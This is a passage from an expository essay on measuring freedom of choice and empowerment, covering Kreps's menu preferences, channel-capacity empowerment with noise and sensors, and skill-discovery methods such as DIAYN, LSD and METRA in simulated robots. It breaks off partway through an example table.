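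The weights still have to be chosen carefully. If each new colour adds 0.03, then 35 cars of different colours score 1 + 1.05 = 2.05 and outrank the menu of a train and a red car. Preventing this requires a limit on the total weight of all colours, as well as on the weight of each one.

### Adding up over future tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for Preference for Flexibility*, approached menus from the chooser's uncertainty. Somebody who books a restaurant today but orders tomorrow may want a longer menu because they don't yet know what they will feel like eating. Write s for a taste they might turn out to have, and u(x, s) for the value of option x under that taste. The value of menu A is:

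V(A) = Σ (the highest u(x, s) among the options x in A), summed over all tastes s

This is the goal-weighted measure with tastes in place of goals and each taste's weight included in u. Kreps proved that, for a finite set of options, a complete and transitive ranking of menus can be represented this way exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is that adding options never makes a menu worse. The second is that if adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it doesn't improve the larger menu either. The formula therefore can't represent people who prefer fewer options, for instance because they choose badly from long menus.

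Counting is a special case. Suppose there are n possible options and one taste for each, and that the taste for option y gives y the value 1 and everything else 0. Then:

1. If y is on the menu, the best available value under the taste for y is 1.
2. If y is not on the menu, the best available value is 0.
3. Adding up over all n tastes gives 1 for each option on the menu, so V(A) is the number of options in A.

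In this special case, a person who wanted the red car and finds only a blue one is as badly off as someone who finds no car.

Defenders of counting don't have to assume tastes that extreme. They can assume that each taste gives its favourite the value 2 and everything else the value 1. A non-empty menu with k options then scores 2 for each of the k tastes whose favourite it includes and 1 for each of the other n − k, for a total of n + k. Since n is fixed, longer menus still score higher. A blue car is now worth something to a person who wanted a red one, but only as much as a train, which seems wrong for most travellers.

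The same calculation shows that different sets of tastes can produce the same ranking of menus, so we can't infer a person's possible tastes from the ranking alone. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini obtained uniqueness results in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) by enriching the set of things people choose between. Their version also allows for people who sometimes prefer commitment. Nehring (1999) extended Kreps's approach to choices that lead to an uncertain menu and gave a simpler proof of the original theorem.

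Nehring and Puppe's formula also has Kreps's form. An attribute such as "being a car" works like a taste that assigns the attribute's weight to every car and 0 to everything else. Unlike in counting, several options can satisfy the same taste.

Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* connects counting to uncertainty in another way. It ranks menu A at least as high as menu B if, under every preference the person might have, A contains something at least as good as everything in B. This often leaves two menus unranked, so one extension scores each menu by counting all the options that appear on at least one menu it matches or beats. If only one preference is possible, the extension ranks menus by their best option, and the other options add nothing. If every conceivable preference is possible, A is sure to match B only when it contains everything in B, so the extension just counts the options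 in A. In this framework, counting is therefore the right rule when nothing is known about the person's preferences.

### The case for counting

Foster's result supports an argument that defenders of counting often make. Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that if people knew their own future wants and everything that would affect them, there would be little case for liberty. They don't, so a society that keeps only the options it currently values will lose some that people later need. If nothing known favours one option over another, there is no reason to weight them differently.

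Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) gives the most thorough philosophical defence of measuring freedom without first valuing the options. Carter distinguishes the value of being free to do a particular thing from the value of freedom as such. A person may have good reason to want more freedom without knowing what they would do with it, just as they may want more money without having decided what to buy. On this view, adding up the values of particular freedoms leaves out part of the value of freedom.

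Carter also argues from consistency. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, he objects that most writers let other goods affect their judgement of how free somebody is overall, but not of whether somebody is free to do a particular thing. The person who can hop home is free to hop, even though hopping is pointless, so it is odd to leave that freedom out when adding up how free they are.

Two further reasons favor keeping preferences out of a measure of freedom. If freedom means being able to get what one wants, a prisoner can become freer by learning to want nothing outside the cell. Isaiah Berlin considered this a serious objection to defining freedom as the satisfaction of desires. Jones and Sugden avoid the problem by using the preferences of reasonable people, but then somebody has to decide who is reasonable. Liberals who want the state to be neutral between ways of life may not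 trust it with that decision, and counting options makes the decision unnecessary.

These arguments show that a measure of freedom can reasonably ignore preferences. They are less successful at showing that a person should prefer the longer menu. Van Hees agrees with Carter that the content of freedom doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, but thinks preferences matter for its value. So one can say that hopping adds to a person's freedom but that the added freedom has no value.

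Carter rejects this, claiming that freedom has value of its own. Pellegrino, in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, replies that freedom is only an enabler, meaning that some actions are valuable only if people do them freely, but the freedom adds no further value. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses a variation on Jones and Sugden's theorem to argue that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. Even if Carter is right, the value of freedom as such would have to be large to outweigh the loss of an option that the person may need.

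A more specific weakness of the argument from ignorance is that counting options ignores what we know about how people's wants are related, even when we don't know which options they will want. We can't say whether a stranger will want to drive next month, but we can safely guess that a stranger who wants a blue car will accept a red one more readily than a train.

In *The Nature and Measurement of Freedom*, Suppes proposes entropy as a measure of freedom, which brings this literature close to Shannon's information theory. The entropy of a person's choice equals the logarithm of the number of options only if every option is equally likely, and it is zero if everybody walks and nobody hops. Entropy therefore gives no weight to options that nobody would choose, but it still counts near-identical ones, since somebody who picks at random among a thousand shades produces almost 10 bits. Suppes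 treats diversity as a separate concept.

### A train and a car, or three cars

Suppose a traveller has to reserve one of two menus today for a journey next month. The mixed menu has a train and a red car. The colour menu has a red, a blue and a green car that are otherwise identical. Counting options ranks the colour menu higher, by three to two.

With probability t, the traveller will be unable to drive. The train is then worth 1 and any car 0. Otherwise any car is worth 1 and the train 0, and a car in the traveller's favourite colour is worth an extra c. Each of the three colours is equally likely to be the favourite. Kreps's formula gives:

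- Mixed menu: t + (1 − t)(1 + c/3)
- Colour menu: (1 − t)(1 + c)

The mixed menu is better when t/(1 − t) is greater than 2c/3. If the right colour adds 3% to the value of a car, the threshold is a chance of just under 2% of being unable to drive. Adding more colours hardly helps the colour menu, because colour can never add more than c. With a thousand cars in a thousand equally likely favourite colours, the threshold rises only to about 2.9%, even though the colour menu now has a thousand options to the mixed menu's two.

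Now suppose the menus are for a taxi driver. The city is about to require all taxis to be one colour, equally likely to be red, blue or green. A car in any other colour will be useless for work, as will the train. The colour menu is certain to contain a usable car, while the mixed menu has a one-in-three chance. Each car is the only usable option in one of the three possible futures, as in the special case where Kreps's formula reduces to counting.

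| | Train, red car | Red, blue, green car |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 2 | 3 |
| Number of options that somebody strictly prefers to the rest | 2 | 3 |
| Number of groups of similar options | 2 | 1 |
| Attribute weights, as above | 2.03 | 1.09 |
| Value to the traveller, with t = 10% and c = 0.03 | 1.009 | 0.927 |
| Value to the taxi driver | 0.33 | 1 |

Counting ranks the menus correctly for the taxi driver but wrongly for the traveller. Grouping similar options or weighting attributes gets the traveller's ranking right and the taxi driver's wrong, because whoever drew up the groups or weights assumed that colour barely matters. A taxi driver who follows the weights loses 0.67, far more than the 0.082 a traveller loses by following the count.

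A planner who doesn't know which of the two people will use the menu can include both in Kreps's sum. If the user is a taxi driver with probability q, the colour menu is better once q exceeds about 11%. Uncertainty about future tastes can therefore justify choosing the longer menu, but the probability required depends on how much each person would value each option.

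## Dust, pendulums and fine sensors: when small physical differences add bits

Options on a menu can be counted directly, but counting the positions an object can reach as it slides along a shelf requires first deciding how far apart two positions must be to count as different. In calculations of empowerment, that distance depends on noise.

### Signal and noise

If a person could place a grain of dust anywhere along a line and read its position with perfect accuracy, the channel capacity would be infinite, as Salge and colleagues point out, because a number with unlimited decimal places can store any amount of information. A computer simulation without noise gives a finite answer, but it isn't useful because nearly every sequence of actions ends in a slightly different state. Empowerment is then just the logarithm of the number of sequences, wherever the agent starts. *Thermodynamic Limits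 of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore defines an "ε-empowerment", which requires the user to state either a resolution ε or a noise model for the sensor.

With noise, two actions count as different only to the extent that their effects stand out from it. In the standard case, the person's actions shift the grain by amounts whose average square is P, and bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with variance N blurs the result. The capacity is:

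C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

P/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. P needs a limit, because a person who could move the grain any distance could space the positions so widely that noise wouldn't matter. If the person controls several independent directions, the total capacity is the sum of the capacities of each direction.

The person can tell apart roughly √(1 + P/N) positions. A P/N ratio of 15 gives √16 = 4 positions, or 2 bits. This is an average, and reaching it requires coding across many placements. Someone who simply aimed at four equally spaced positions would miss about one time in sixteen.

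### Two hundred bits of dust

Now suppose there are 100 grains, and the person can move each one independently along its own line with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15. Each grain contributes 2 bits, so their empowerment over the dust is 200 bits. If the person cares only whether the room is clean or dirty, and can reliably make it either, their empowerment over that outcome is 1 bit.

Better tweezers or a better microscope would reduce the noise. Halving the variance N doubles the ratio to 30, and halving the typical size of the error, which is the square root of N, raises the ratio to 60:

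| | Original noise | Half the variance | Half the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Bits per grain | 2 | 2.48 | 2.97 |
| Bits for 100 grains | 200 | 248 | 297 |
| Bits for clean or dirty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once the ratio is high, each halving of the typical error adds nearly one bit per grain of dust, with no upper limit. The added bits don't let the person do anything new with the room, unless they care about the exact positions of dust.

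The formula also gives more bits when effort is spread thinly. Suppose the person has a fixed total effort, enough for a ratio of 1,500 on a single grain. Putting it all into that grain gives 5.3 bits. Dividing it equally among 100 grains gives the 200 bits above, and among 1,000 grains, 661 bits.

Real people don't have this much control over dust. One sweep of a broom moves thousands of grains together, and the number of independent directions can't exceed the number of independent adjustments the person can make in the time allowed. But that limit rises with more time, since someone with tweezers can move the grains one by one. If Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are right that human goals are few and coarse compared with the states of the world, most of the added directions will be irrelevant variables.

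### Why the pendulum stood up

But fine physical control isn't always trivial. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) used empowerment to control a simulated pole attached to a motor. Holding the one-metre, one-kilogram pole horizontal would take a torque of 9.81 newton metres, but the motor could supply only 5, so it had to swing the pole back and forth to raise it.

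The controller had no goal. Every 0.2 seconds it compared five possible torques and chose the one leading to the state with the highest empowerment, which it calculated from all 125 sequences of three further torques. The pole swung up and stayed balanced. Its path closely resembled the one it took under an optimal controller that Jung and colleagues had set to bring it upright as fast as possible.

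The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting angles. It also swung a two-link robot, similar to a gymnast on a high bar, up into a handstand. However, one of the robot's three available actions was a balancing routine that the researchers had designed for the handstand.

In a further experiment, the empowerment agent had to learn how the pole moves while controlling it. It settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm rewarded for balancing, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the states. RMAX did somewhat better in the end, as expected given its reward. The comparison of learning speeds is biased towards empowerment, because RMAX also had to discover where the reward was and used a cruder model.

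Empowerment is high in the upright position because gravity magnifies small pushes there. A pole that starts to fall keeps accelerating away from the top, whereas gravity pulls a hanging pole back. For a pole of this length, ignoring friction, a small push at the top changes the angle 0.6 seconds later about 3.4 times as much as the same push at the bottom. With the same noise, pushes at the top therefore lead to more distinguishable angles.

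Jung and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment wouldn't hold the pole at an arbitrary slant if that were the goal, but they consider balancing upright the natural task when none is specified. They also note that all their tasks are about survival, since a fallen bicycle stays fallen whatever the rider does and so has zero empowerment. In such tasks, keeping options open largely coincides with avoiding disaster.

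The experiments are less informative about irrelevant variables, because they included no obvious ones, such as a dial on the bicycle's handlebars. The pendulum's state consisted of its angle and speed, and the bicycle's of its lean, its handlebar angle and how fast each was changing.

The researchers' expectations also influenced the results. The simulated physics had no noise, so Jung and colleagues added some, choosing the amount by trial and error. They also looked informally for the shortest look-ahead that produced "the desired effect". This is ordinary engineering practice, but it means they used their knowledge of the intended outcome to set up a measure that contains no goals.

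### Sensitivity to small pushes

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, later made the connection with sensitivity precise. They assume that actions are small, so that doubling a push doubles its effect, and proceed as follows:

1. For each action and each later state, they calculate how much the state would change per unit of action. This is a derivative, which they find by multiplying together the effects of the intervening steps.
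2. They collect these derivatives in a matrix, a table with one row for each component of the later states and one column for each component of the actions.
3. They break the matrix down into independent directions, each of which multiplies a push by some factor k.
4. They apply the Gaussian formula to each direction and divide the available effort among the directions so as to maximise the total.

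If the effort in one direction is P, that direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + k²P/N) bits. Doubling k adds at most one bit. The Lyapunov exponent is the usual measure of how fast neighbouring paths separate, and the same framework covers a version of it restricted to directions that the agent controls.

The ranking of two situations can depend on how strong the agent is. Suppose one situation triples a push in a single direction, while another doubles it in two directions, and the noise variance is 1. With a total effort of 0.5, the first gives 1.23 bits and the second 1 bit. With a total effort of 20, the first gives 3.75 bits and the second 5.36. Salge and colleagues found a reversal of this kind with the pendulum. At some settings, a controller with a more powerful motor left the pole hanging at the bottom instead of balancing it upright, because it was strong enough to reach any position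 from there.

Sensitivity is useful when it lets a small action produce a difference that somebody wants. Jung and colleagues mention a goalkeeper who waits in the middle of the goal before a penalty because either side is then within reach. But suppose a peg board has 64 identical trays at the bottom, and a slight change in the release point determines which tray a ball lands in. If the board is repeatable and the player's hand is steady enough to select any tray, the player has 6 bits of empowerment. The matrix of derivatives is the same whether or not a tray holds a prize, but this control is useful only if one does. If all the trays are empty, the board only turns a trivial difference in the hand into a larger but still trivial difference in where the ball lands.

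Sensitivity can also be a disadvantage. Someone carrying a tray of glasses wants small pushes to have small effects. Channel capacity reflects part of this problem, because sensitivity magnifies a disturbance that arrives with a push as much as the push itself, leaving their ratio unchanged. Greater sensitivity then adds bits only by making the result stand out from later noise, such as sensor errors. But if the carrier's hands are steady and nothing else disturbs the tray, a wobblier tray has higher empowerment.

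### Causing a difference without being able to foresee it

To use the peg board, the player must know which release point leads to which tray. A channel capacity calculation takes the table p(s|a) as given, so it assumes that whoever chooses the actions knows how likely each action is to lead to each state.

Suppose an electrician rewires a lamp's switch every night, so that "up" is equally likely to mean on or off the next day. The switch always determines whether the lamp is on. Someone who knows the day's wiring has 1 bit of empowerment, while someone who doesn't has zero, because for them both positions give an even chance of light. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that an agent that can distinguish the relevant circumstances has, on average, at least as much empowerment as one that can't.

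*Active Inference* distinguishes three kinds of empowerment. Objective empowerment is based on how the environment actually works, subjective empowerment is based on the agent's beliefs about how it works, and "true" empowerment is what the agent can actually do. In the paper's simulated maze, subjective empowerment rises as the agent explores and learns.

The distinction matters when one party calculates another's empowerment. A robot with an exact simulation of the peg board would calculate 6 bits for the player, even if the player had no idea where the ball would land. Using the player's own beliefs would correct this, but could then credit a player who has false beliefs with control they don't have. Salge and colleagues describe how an agent that is still learning faces a further difficulty, because it can't tell a state it doesn't yet understand from one that is truly random.

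A measure that takes people's knowledge into account excludes influence they can't steer. It still counts control over the dial and the dust, because a person can know exactly where each grain will land and not care.

### Reacting along the way

The pendulum controller evaluated fixed sequences of actions, as if the agent would carry out each one without observing anything along the way. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) shows that this can badly underestimate control in a noisy environment.

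The first test is a grid world in which a narrow, three-step bridge leads to a large open area. Water on both sides kills the agent, and wind sometimes pushes it to a random neighbouring cell. Most fixed action sequences eventually end in the water, so ordinary empowerment falls as the agent steps onto the bridge and recovers only after the halfway point. An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment therefore stays on the near side. Process empowerment is calculated over policies that respond to each gust, and it rises steadily across the bridge. Without wind, the two measures are equal.

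In a second test, a simple guide pushed the agent down a hallway and into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Without noise, mixing in actions that increase either kind of empowerment steered the agent around the obstacle. When a fifth of all steps were random, only process empowerment worked. It also kept the agent on a small racetrack where the guide sometimes steered it off.

These tests are good evidence that a measure of influence should allow for reactions. A person crossing a real bridge looks where they are going, and a goal-weighted measure that takes the best plan for each goal can include plans that react to what the person sees. But reacting also improves control over useless things. Somebody who sees where a grain of dust has landed can nudge it again, which reduces the final error and adds bits for the dust's position, while the choice between clean and dirty stays at 1 bit.

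Process empowerment can also be high when the agent has no influence, because it measures how much information the final state shares with the agent's actions and everything the agent observed along the way. Suppose the random display in room B picks one of its 1,024 pictures at the first step and keeps showing it. The first picture then perfectly predicts the last, so process empowerment is 10 bits, while ordinary empowerment is zero because the person has no influence on the display.

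Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes noise from the environment. They describe a purer version that would leave out the intermediate observations when measuring influence, but don't yet have an equally convenient way to compute it. Directed information, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, gives zero for the display while still allowing the agent to react. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) traces that definition to Capdepuy's 2011 work and adopts it as its starting point.

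### Empowerment stops at the sensors

Defenders of empowerment can reply that the dust example uses the wrong channel. Empowerment runs from an agent's actions to its own sensors, and no human eye can resolve the positions of 100 grains to within a fraction of a millimetre. In the box-pushing world, an agent that can move the box but can't see it gains no empowerment from being near it. Senses also use energy, so evolution tends to remove those that don't benefit the animal enough to justify it. An animal's sensors therefore already exclude most of the microstate from its empowerment.

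This is a good reply to the 200-bit figure. Suppose a person can distinguish only eight levels of dust on each of ten shelves. Their empowerment over the dust is then at most 10 × log₂ 8 = 30 bits, and finer tweezers can't raise that limit. But 30 bits is still far more than the 1 bit for clean or dirty. The reply doesn't help with the dial in room B, because the person can read every setting. Human eyes are general-purpose, so people can see many differences they have no use for at the moment.

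How sensors are selected also matters. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv evolved sensors for an agent on a grid, where the concentration of a marker substance was highest at the centre. Agents that started near the centre evolved sensors clustered around it, while those that started far away evolved sensors that mostly indicated a heading. The sensors suited their surroundings, but they were selected for empowerment, minus a small penalty per sensor. A sensor for a useless dial would therefore survive if its 10 bits outweighed the penalty. Selection for survival would be stricter, because the sensor would also have to help the animal live or reproduce.

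Artificial agents often have no evolutionary history, so a designer has to choose what counts as an observation. Jung and colleagues used the full state of each simulated machine. Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants an agent to focus on changing its location could calculate empowerment using only a location sensor. This would probably work, but the designer would be deciding what matters by choosing the sensor.

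In a deterministic world, counting sensor readings gives exactly the same ranking as a goal-weighted measure with one equally weighted goal per reading, just as counting options was a special case of Kreps's formula. Choosing a sensor therefore amounts to writing a list of equally weighted goals.

A careless choice can also make equivalent positions look different. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 it can reach two readings, 1 and 2, while at 1.0 either step leaves the reading at 1. The agent seems to have more control at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere. If states had to be some minimum distance apart to count as different, someone would still have to choose the distance and the units.

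Making the sensor coarser doesn't solve the problem in general, because the agent also misses differences that turn out to matter. Salge and colleagues observe that the opposite extreme is no better, because if an agent can sense and do everything, every state scores the same and empowerment gives no guidance. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" and leave the right level of detail as an open question. The answer depends partly on what people want. A sensor that doesn't detect the colour of cars would suit the traveller who only needs to get somewhere, but the taxi driver needs to see the colour to know whether a car is usable.

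## Simulated robots that learn distinguishable but useless poses

Simulated robots usually have precise sensors, so a program can distinguish knee angles that differ by a fraction of a degree. When researchers rewarded such robots for behaving in distinguishable ways, many learned to stay in one place and hold slightly different poses.

Simulated robots have learned distinguishable but useless poses in research on skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in a given task. In skill discovery, the robot first practises without a task and builds a repertoire of behaviours, called skills. A controller can later choose among these skills to perform a task.

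### Rewarding a robot for being recognisable

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods in *Diversity is All You Need* (2018). DIAYN, as they abbreviate it, works as follows:

1. At the start of each run, the program picks a skill label z at random.
2. The robot chooses its actions by a policy that depends on both its current state s and the label.
3. A second program, the discriminator, sees the state but not the label. It estimates the probability q(z|s) that each label is the right one.
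4. The robot earns log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z) for the true label, where p(z) is the chance of picking that label in the first place.

With four equally likely labels, the robot earns 2 bits at a step if the discriminator is certain of the right label, and nothing if the discriminator can only guess. The average reward is never higher than the mutual information I(S;Z) between states and labels, and it equals I(S;Z) when the discriminator's estimates are correct. The complete objective adds two terms involving the robot's actions A:

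I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

Subtracting I(A;Z|S) prevents the robot from earning reward for actions that identify the skill but do not affect the state. The right-hand side is largest when the labels are varied, the label can be inferred from the state, and actions are as random as possible within each skill.

DIAYN is closely related to empowerment, but empowerment takes the action sequences as given and finds the best probabilities for them, while DIAYN fixes the probabilities of the labels and searches for behaviours to attach to them. Swapping the labels among the behaviours makes no difference, whereas Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed that similarly reshuffling people's goals can leave every goal unachieved.

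### Why a pose is enough

Suppose a robot has four skills, which bend the same knee to 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If the sensor is accurate, the discriminator always identifies the skill once the knee is in position, and the mutual information is 2 bits. Four skills that walk fifty metres north, south, east and west also give 2 bits, the most that four labels can give, so the mutual information does not favour walking.

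In practice, walking tends to score lower because it is harder to do reliably. If the robot goes in one of the three wrong directions one time in twenty, its final position gives only about 1.63 bits of information about the label.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trace the problem to mutual information staying the same when the states are rescaled. Shrinking every movement to a thousandth of its size doesn't change the score, as long as the sensor can still resolve the movements. Many different sets of skills therefore reach the maximum, and training tends to find the easiest, usually a set of static poses. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) makes a similar point with two sets of skills that have equal mutual information, although one explores much better.

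Mutual information also equals H(S) − H(S|Z). As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the first term rewards visiting many states overall and the second rewards visiting few states within each skill. With four labels, the difference can't exceed 2 bits however many states the robot visits, so the objective doesn't reward further exploration once the difference reaches that limit.

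Once a robot has found recognisable poses, it also has little incentive to leave them. Campos Camúñez, Trott and colleagues analysed this in *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) using a small grid world with two skills. A skill gets the full reward in a state that only it visits, but no reward in a state that neither skill has visited, because that state isn't yet associated with either skill.

DIAYN's bonus for random actions provides some protection. If the actions make the knee shake, the discriminator can tell the four angles apart only if they differ by more than the shaking moves the knee. But a few degrees may be enough, since the required spacing depends on the noise, as it did with the dust grains.

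### Robots that moved less than random ones

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on standard simulated robots, including a four-legged "Ant", a "Humanoid" and a two-legged runner called "HalfCheetah", repeating each experiment eight times. On Ant and HalfCheetah, robots trained with DIAYN or a related method, DADS, finished closer to their starting state on average than a robot taking random actions. Random actions shift the body about, whereas a robot that keeps still is easier to recognise.

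More training could make the skills less useful. In one test, a controller had to use HalfCheetah's skills to jump over hurdles. The controller did worse with DIAYN and DADS skills as their training progressed from 500,000 to 2 million runs. Park and colleagues attribute this to the robots' growing tendency toward predictable poses.

Their own method, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), makes the robot's score depend on how far it moves. A learned function φ turns each state into a point in a space with, say, two dimensions, and the skill label z is now a direction in that space. Over a run from state s₀ to state s_T, training maximises:

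(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, subject to |φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ |x − y| for all states x and y

The first part is the distance moved in direction z, multiplied by the length of z. The constraint, a Lipschitz condition, stops φ from placing two states further apart than they are, so a higher score requires a larger change in the state. Without this constraint, φ could turn a one-degree bend of the knee into an enormous displacement.

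Park and colleagues compared the methods by sampling 200 runs and counting the one-by-one squares of floor the robot crossed. LSD covered more squares than six earlier methods on both Ant and Humanoid. It even beat versions of those methods in which the discriminator saw only the robot's position on the floor. This restriction excludes poses, but it also discourages useful skills that don't involve travelling, and it requires a designer to decide in advance that position matters, much like choosing a coarser sensor for empowerment.

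A simpler test used a point that moves on a plane. The agents trained in runs of 10 steps and then had 100 steps to reach a random goal. The table shows how often they succeeded without further training:

| Goals drawn from within | ±10 | ±20 | ±40 | ±80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| DIAYN | 41% | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| DIAYN, with a policy that doesn't see position | 100% | 80% | 35% | 15% |

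This test shows that LSD's skills, which are directions, still work far outside the area where the agent practised, whereas DIAYN's skills are tied to particular places. The agent is a point with no joints, so the test is not about poses.

LSD didn't eliminate poses altogether. When Ant learned 16 separate skills instead of a continuous range of directions, five moved the robot across the floor, six rotated it, two flipped it over and three were poses.

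The method also depends on how one measures the distance between states. Metres travelled and radians of knee rotation are not directly comparable, so Park and colleagues rescaled each component of the state by how much it varied in 10,000 runs of a random policy. They note that the constraint may not mean much when the robot sees only camera images, because small movements can change many pixels and large ones only a few.

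### Measuring difference in steps

Two years later, at the same conference, the lead author of LSD and two new co-authors presented a method that avoids the choice of units. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, define the distance between two states as the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one to the other. They keep LSD's score but replace the constraint with:

|φ(s) − φ(s′)| ≤ 1 for every pair of states one step apart

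φ can move by at most 1 per step, so two states whose shortest connecting route takes k steps are at most k apart under φ. With labels of length 1, the score for a whole run therefore can't exceed the number of steps in the shortest route from its first state to its last. The score is at most 5 for a pose that takes 5 steps to reach and at most 200 for a place 200 steps away.

This replaces mutual information with a "Wasserstein dependency measure". Both measure how much the pairing of labels and states differs from what it would be if the two were unrelated. Mutual information depends only on the probabilities, while the Wasserstein measure also depends on how far apart the states are.

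Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated tasks. Ant and HalfCheetah received their joint angles and positions, while the four-legged Quadruped, the Humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only 64-by-64-pixel images. Over eight repetitions, METRA had the best coverage in most comparisons. Quadruped and Humanoid learned to move around from images only with METRA.

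Some of the other methods rewarded robots only for finding unfamiliar states or movements. These methods failed to explore even Ant's floor, because the robot can keep trying new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere. So trying to visit every distinguishable state led to much the same practical problem as recognising skills from their states.

The researchers' measure of success also favoured travel. For the walking robots they counted squares of floor, or intervals along a line for HalfCheetah, so a robot with a thousand poses in one square would score 1. In the kitchen they counted how many of six chosen tasks the robot completed, such as moving a kettle. They also coloured the floor under Quadruped and Humanoid so the robots could locate themselves from the images. These choices are reasonable for testing whether robots learn to get around, but they reflect the researchers'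 view of which differences are useful.

The additional task tests depend less on floor squares. A controller using METRA's skills performed best or nearly best on five tasks, although four of these involved reaching places and the fifth was jumping hurdles.

### Distance in place of goals

Step distance reduces the weight of many irrelevant variables without anyone having to list goals. This weighting is sensible because a robot can usually reach a particular pose within a few steps when it needs to, so it loses little by not having practised it. Learning to cross a field takes much longer, and many possible tasks might require it.

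But a variable's relevance doesn't depend on how long it takes to change. If the dial in room B turns by one setting per step, its two ends are 1,023 steps apart, and METRA's score gives it more weight than almost anything else nearby. If the person can type in a setting directly, every setting is one step away and the dial gets little weight. The dial is equally useless either way, and a goal distribution that ignores it would give it no weight in both cases.

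The board of switches gives the same result. In three time steps, the person can either flip three switches, ending three steps from the starting position, or enter a room one step away. METRA's score can therefore reach 3 under the board policy but only 1 under the assistance policy, even though the board policy leaves the person locked out of every room.

Step distance also gives little weight to some actions that people care about a lot, such as pressing a fire alarm or turning off a life-support machine, because each takes only one step. For a robot that communicates in sign language, small differences in hand position change the meaning, so DIAYN's recognisable poses might be more useful than METRA's long walks. A goal distribution can give these outcomes whatever weight they deserve, but only if its designer includes them.

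Irreversible changes are a further difficulty for METRA. It represents states as points in ordinary space, where the distance from x to y is the same as from y to x, so when one direction takes fewer steps, it has to use the smaller number. Breaking a vase may take one step, while no number of steps will restore it, so METRA counts the broken vase as at most one step from the intact one. Park, Rybkin and Levine acknowledge that this symmetry may be too restrictive where changes are hard to undo, and suggest a distance that can differ by direction.

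METRA's filtering also depends on how many skills the robot can learn. When the labels had only two dimensions, φ learned to track the robot's position on the floor, because states differ most in those directions. With a set of separate labels, the robots also learned backflips and static postures. Having few dimensions limits which kinds of movement METRA can represent, but useless kinds can reappear when it can represent more.

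### Is it still mutual information?

In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA's success doesn't require abandoning mutual information. They explain the part of METRA that learns φ separately from the part that trains the robot.

They show that METRA's objective for training φ is approximately a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions, where a transition is a state together with the next one. The bound comes from contrastive learning, in which a program learns to match each transition with the skill that produced it and to separate it from other skills. Replacing METRA's objective for φ with the contrastive one did not noticeably change Ant's coverage.

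The robot's reward is different. In the contrastive bound, one term rewards the robot for moving in the direction of its label and another penalises transitions that also fit other labels. METRA's reward contains only the first. Zheng and colleagues call the missing term "anti-exploration", and when they included it in their own method, the robot failed to discover skills. They interpret the remaining reward as a lower bound on an information bottleneck, which is the mutual information minus a second information term:

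I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;φ(S′) − φ(S))

Here S′ is the state after S. The subtraction favours compressing each transition into a simple change in φ.

Contrastive successor features is a method that learns φ with the contrastive objective and omits the anti-exploration term. In a comparison with METRA and other methods on six tasks, each repeated ten times, it matched the best earlier methods for coverage on four tasks. It clearly beat METRA on a task in which a robot arm pushes objects around a bin, but METRA did better on Quadruped. The new method was better at reaching goals on Ant and somewhat worse on Quadruped, Humanoid and the kitchen.

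These results support the claim that robots can learn good skills without an explicit Wasserstein distance. They also support the original complaint about mutual information, because maximising it alone still failed, and Zheng and colleagues say that it may be insufficient for learning diverse skills. The form of the reward also matters, since performance collapsed when they replaced it with three others. LSD, METRA and the new method all reward changes in φ, which add up over a run to the total displacement. A robot that rocks back and forth between two poses therefore gains nothing overall, because each movement cancels the last.

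They also question whether METRA enforces its step limit. They argue that the limit applies to the average squared change in φ, so small changes at some steps can offset a large change at another. After training METRA on Ant, they measured an average of 0.988, close to the predicted 1, with individual values spread around it. But their analysis omits that METRA's training procedure counts each pair of states as at most 0.001 below the limit, however small the change between them. Small changes can therefore offset very little of a large one, so the constraint is probably closer to a separate limit for each pair than their analysis implies.

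### Skills that mutual information leaves out

Maximising mutual information can also lead a robot to omit a skill that somebody would want. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that skills chosen this way don't, in general, include the best policy for every reward function. They treat a skill-learning method as a choice of probabilities over all possible policies and study the choice that maximises the information exactly, so the missing policies aren't a result of poor training.

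A small example shows how it arises. Suppose a robot has four behaviours, which lead to three places with these probabilities:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for place 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
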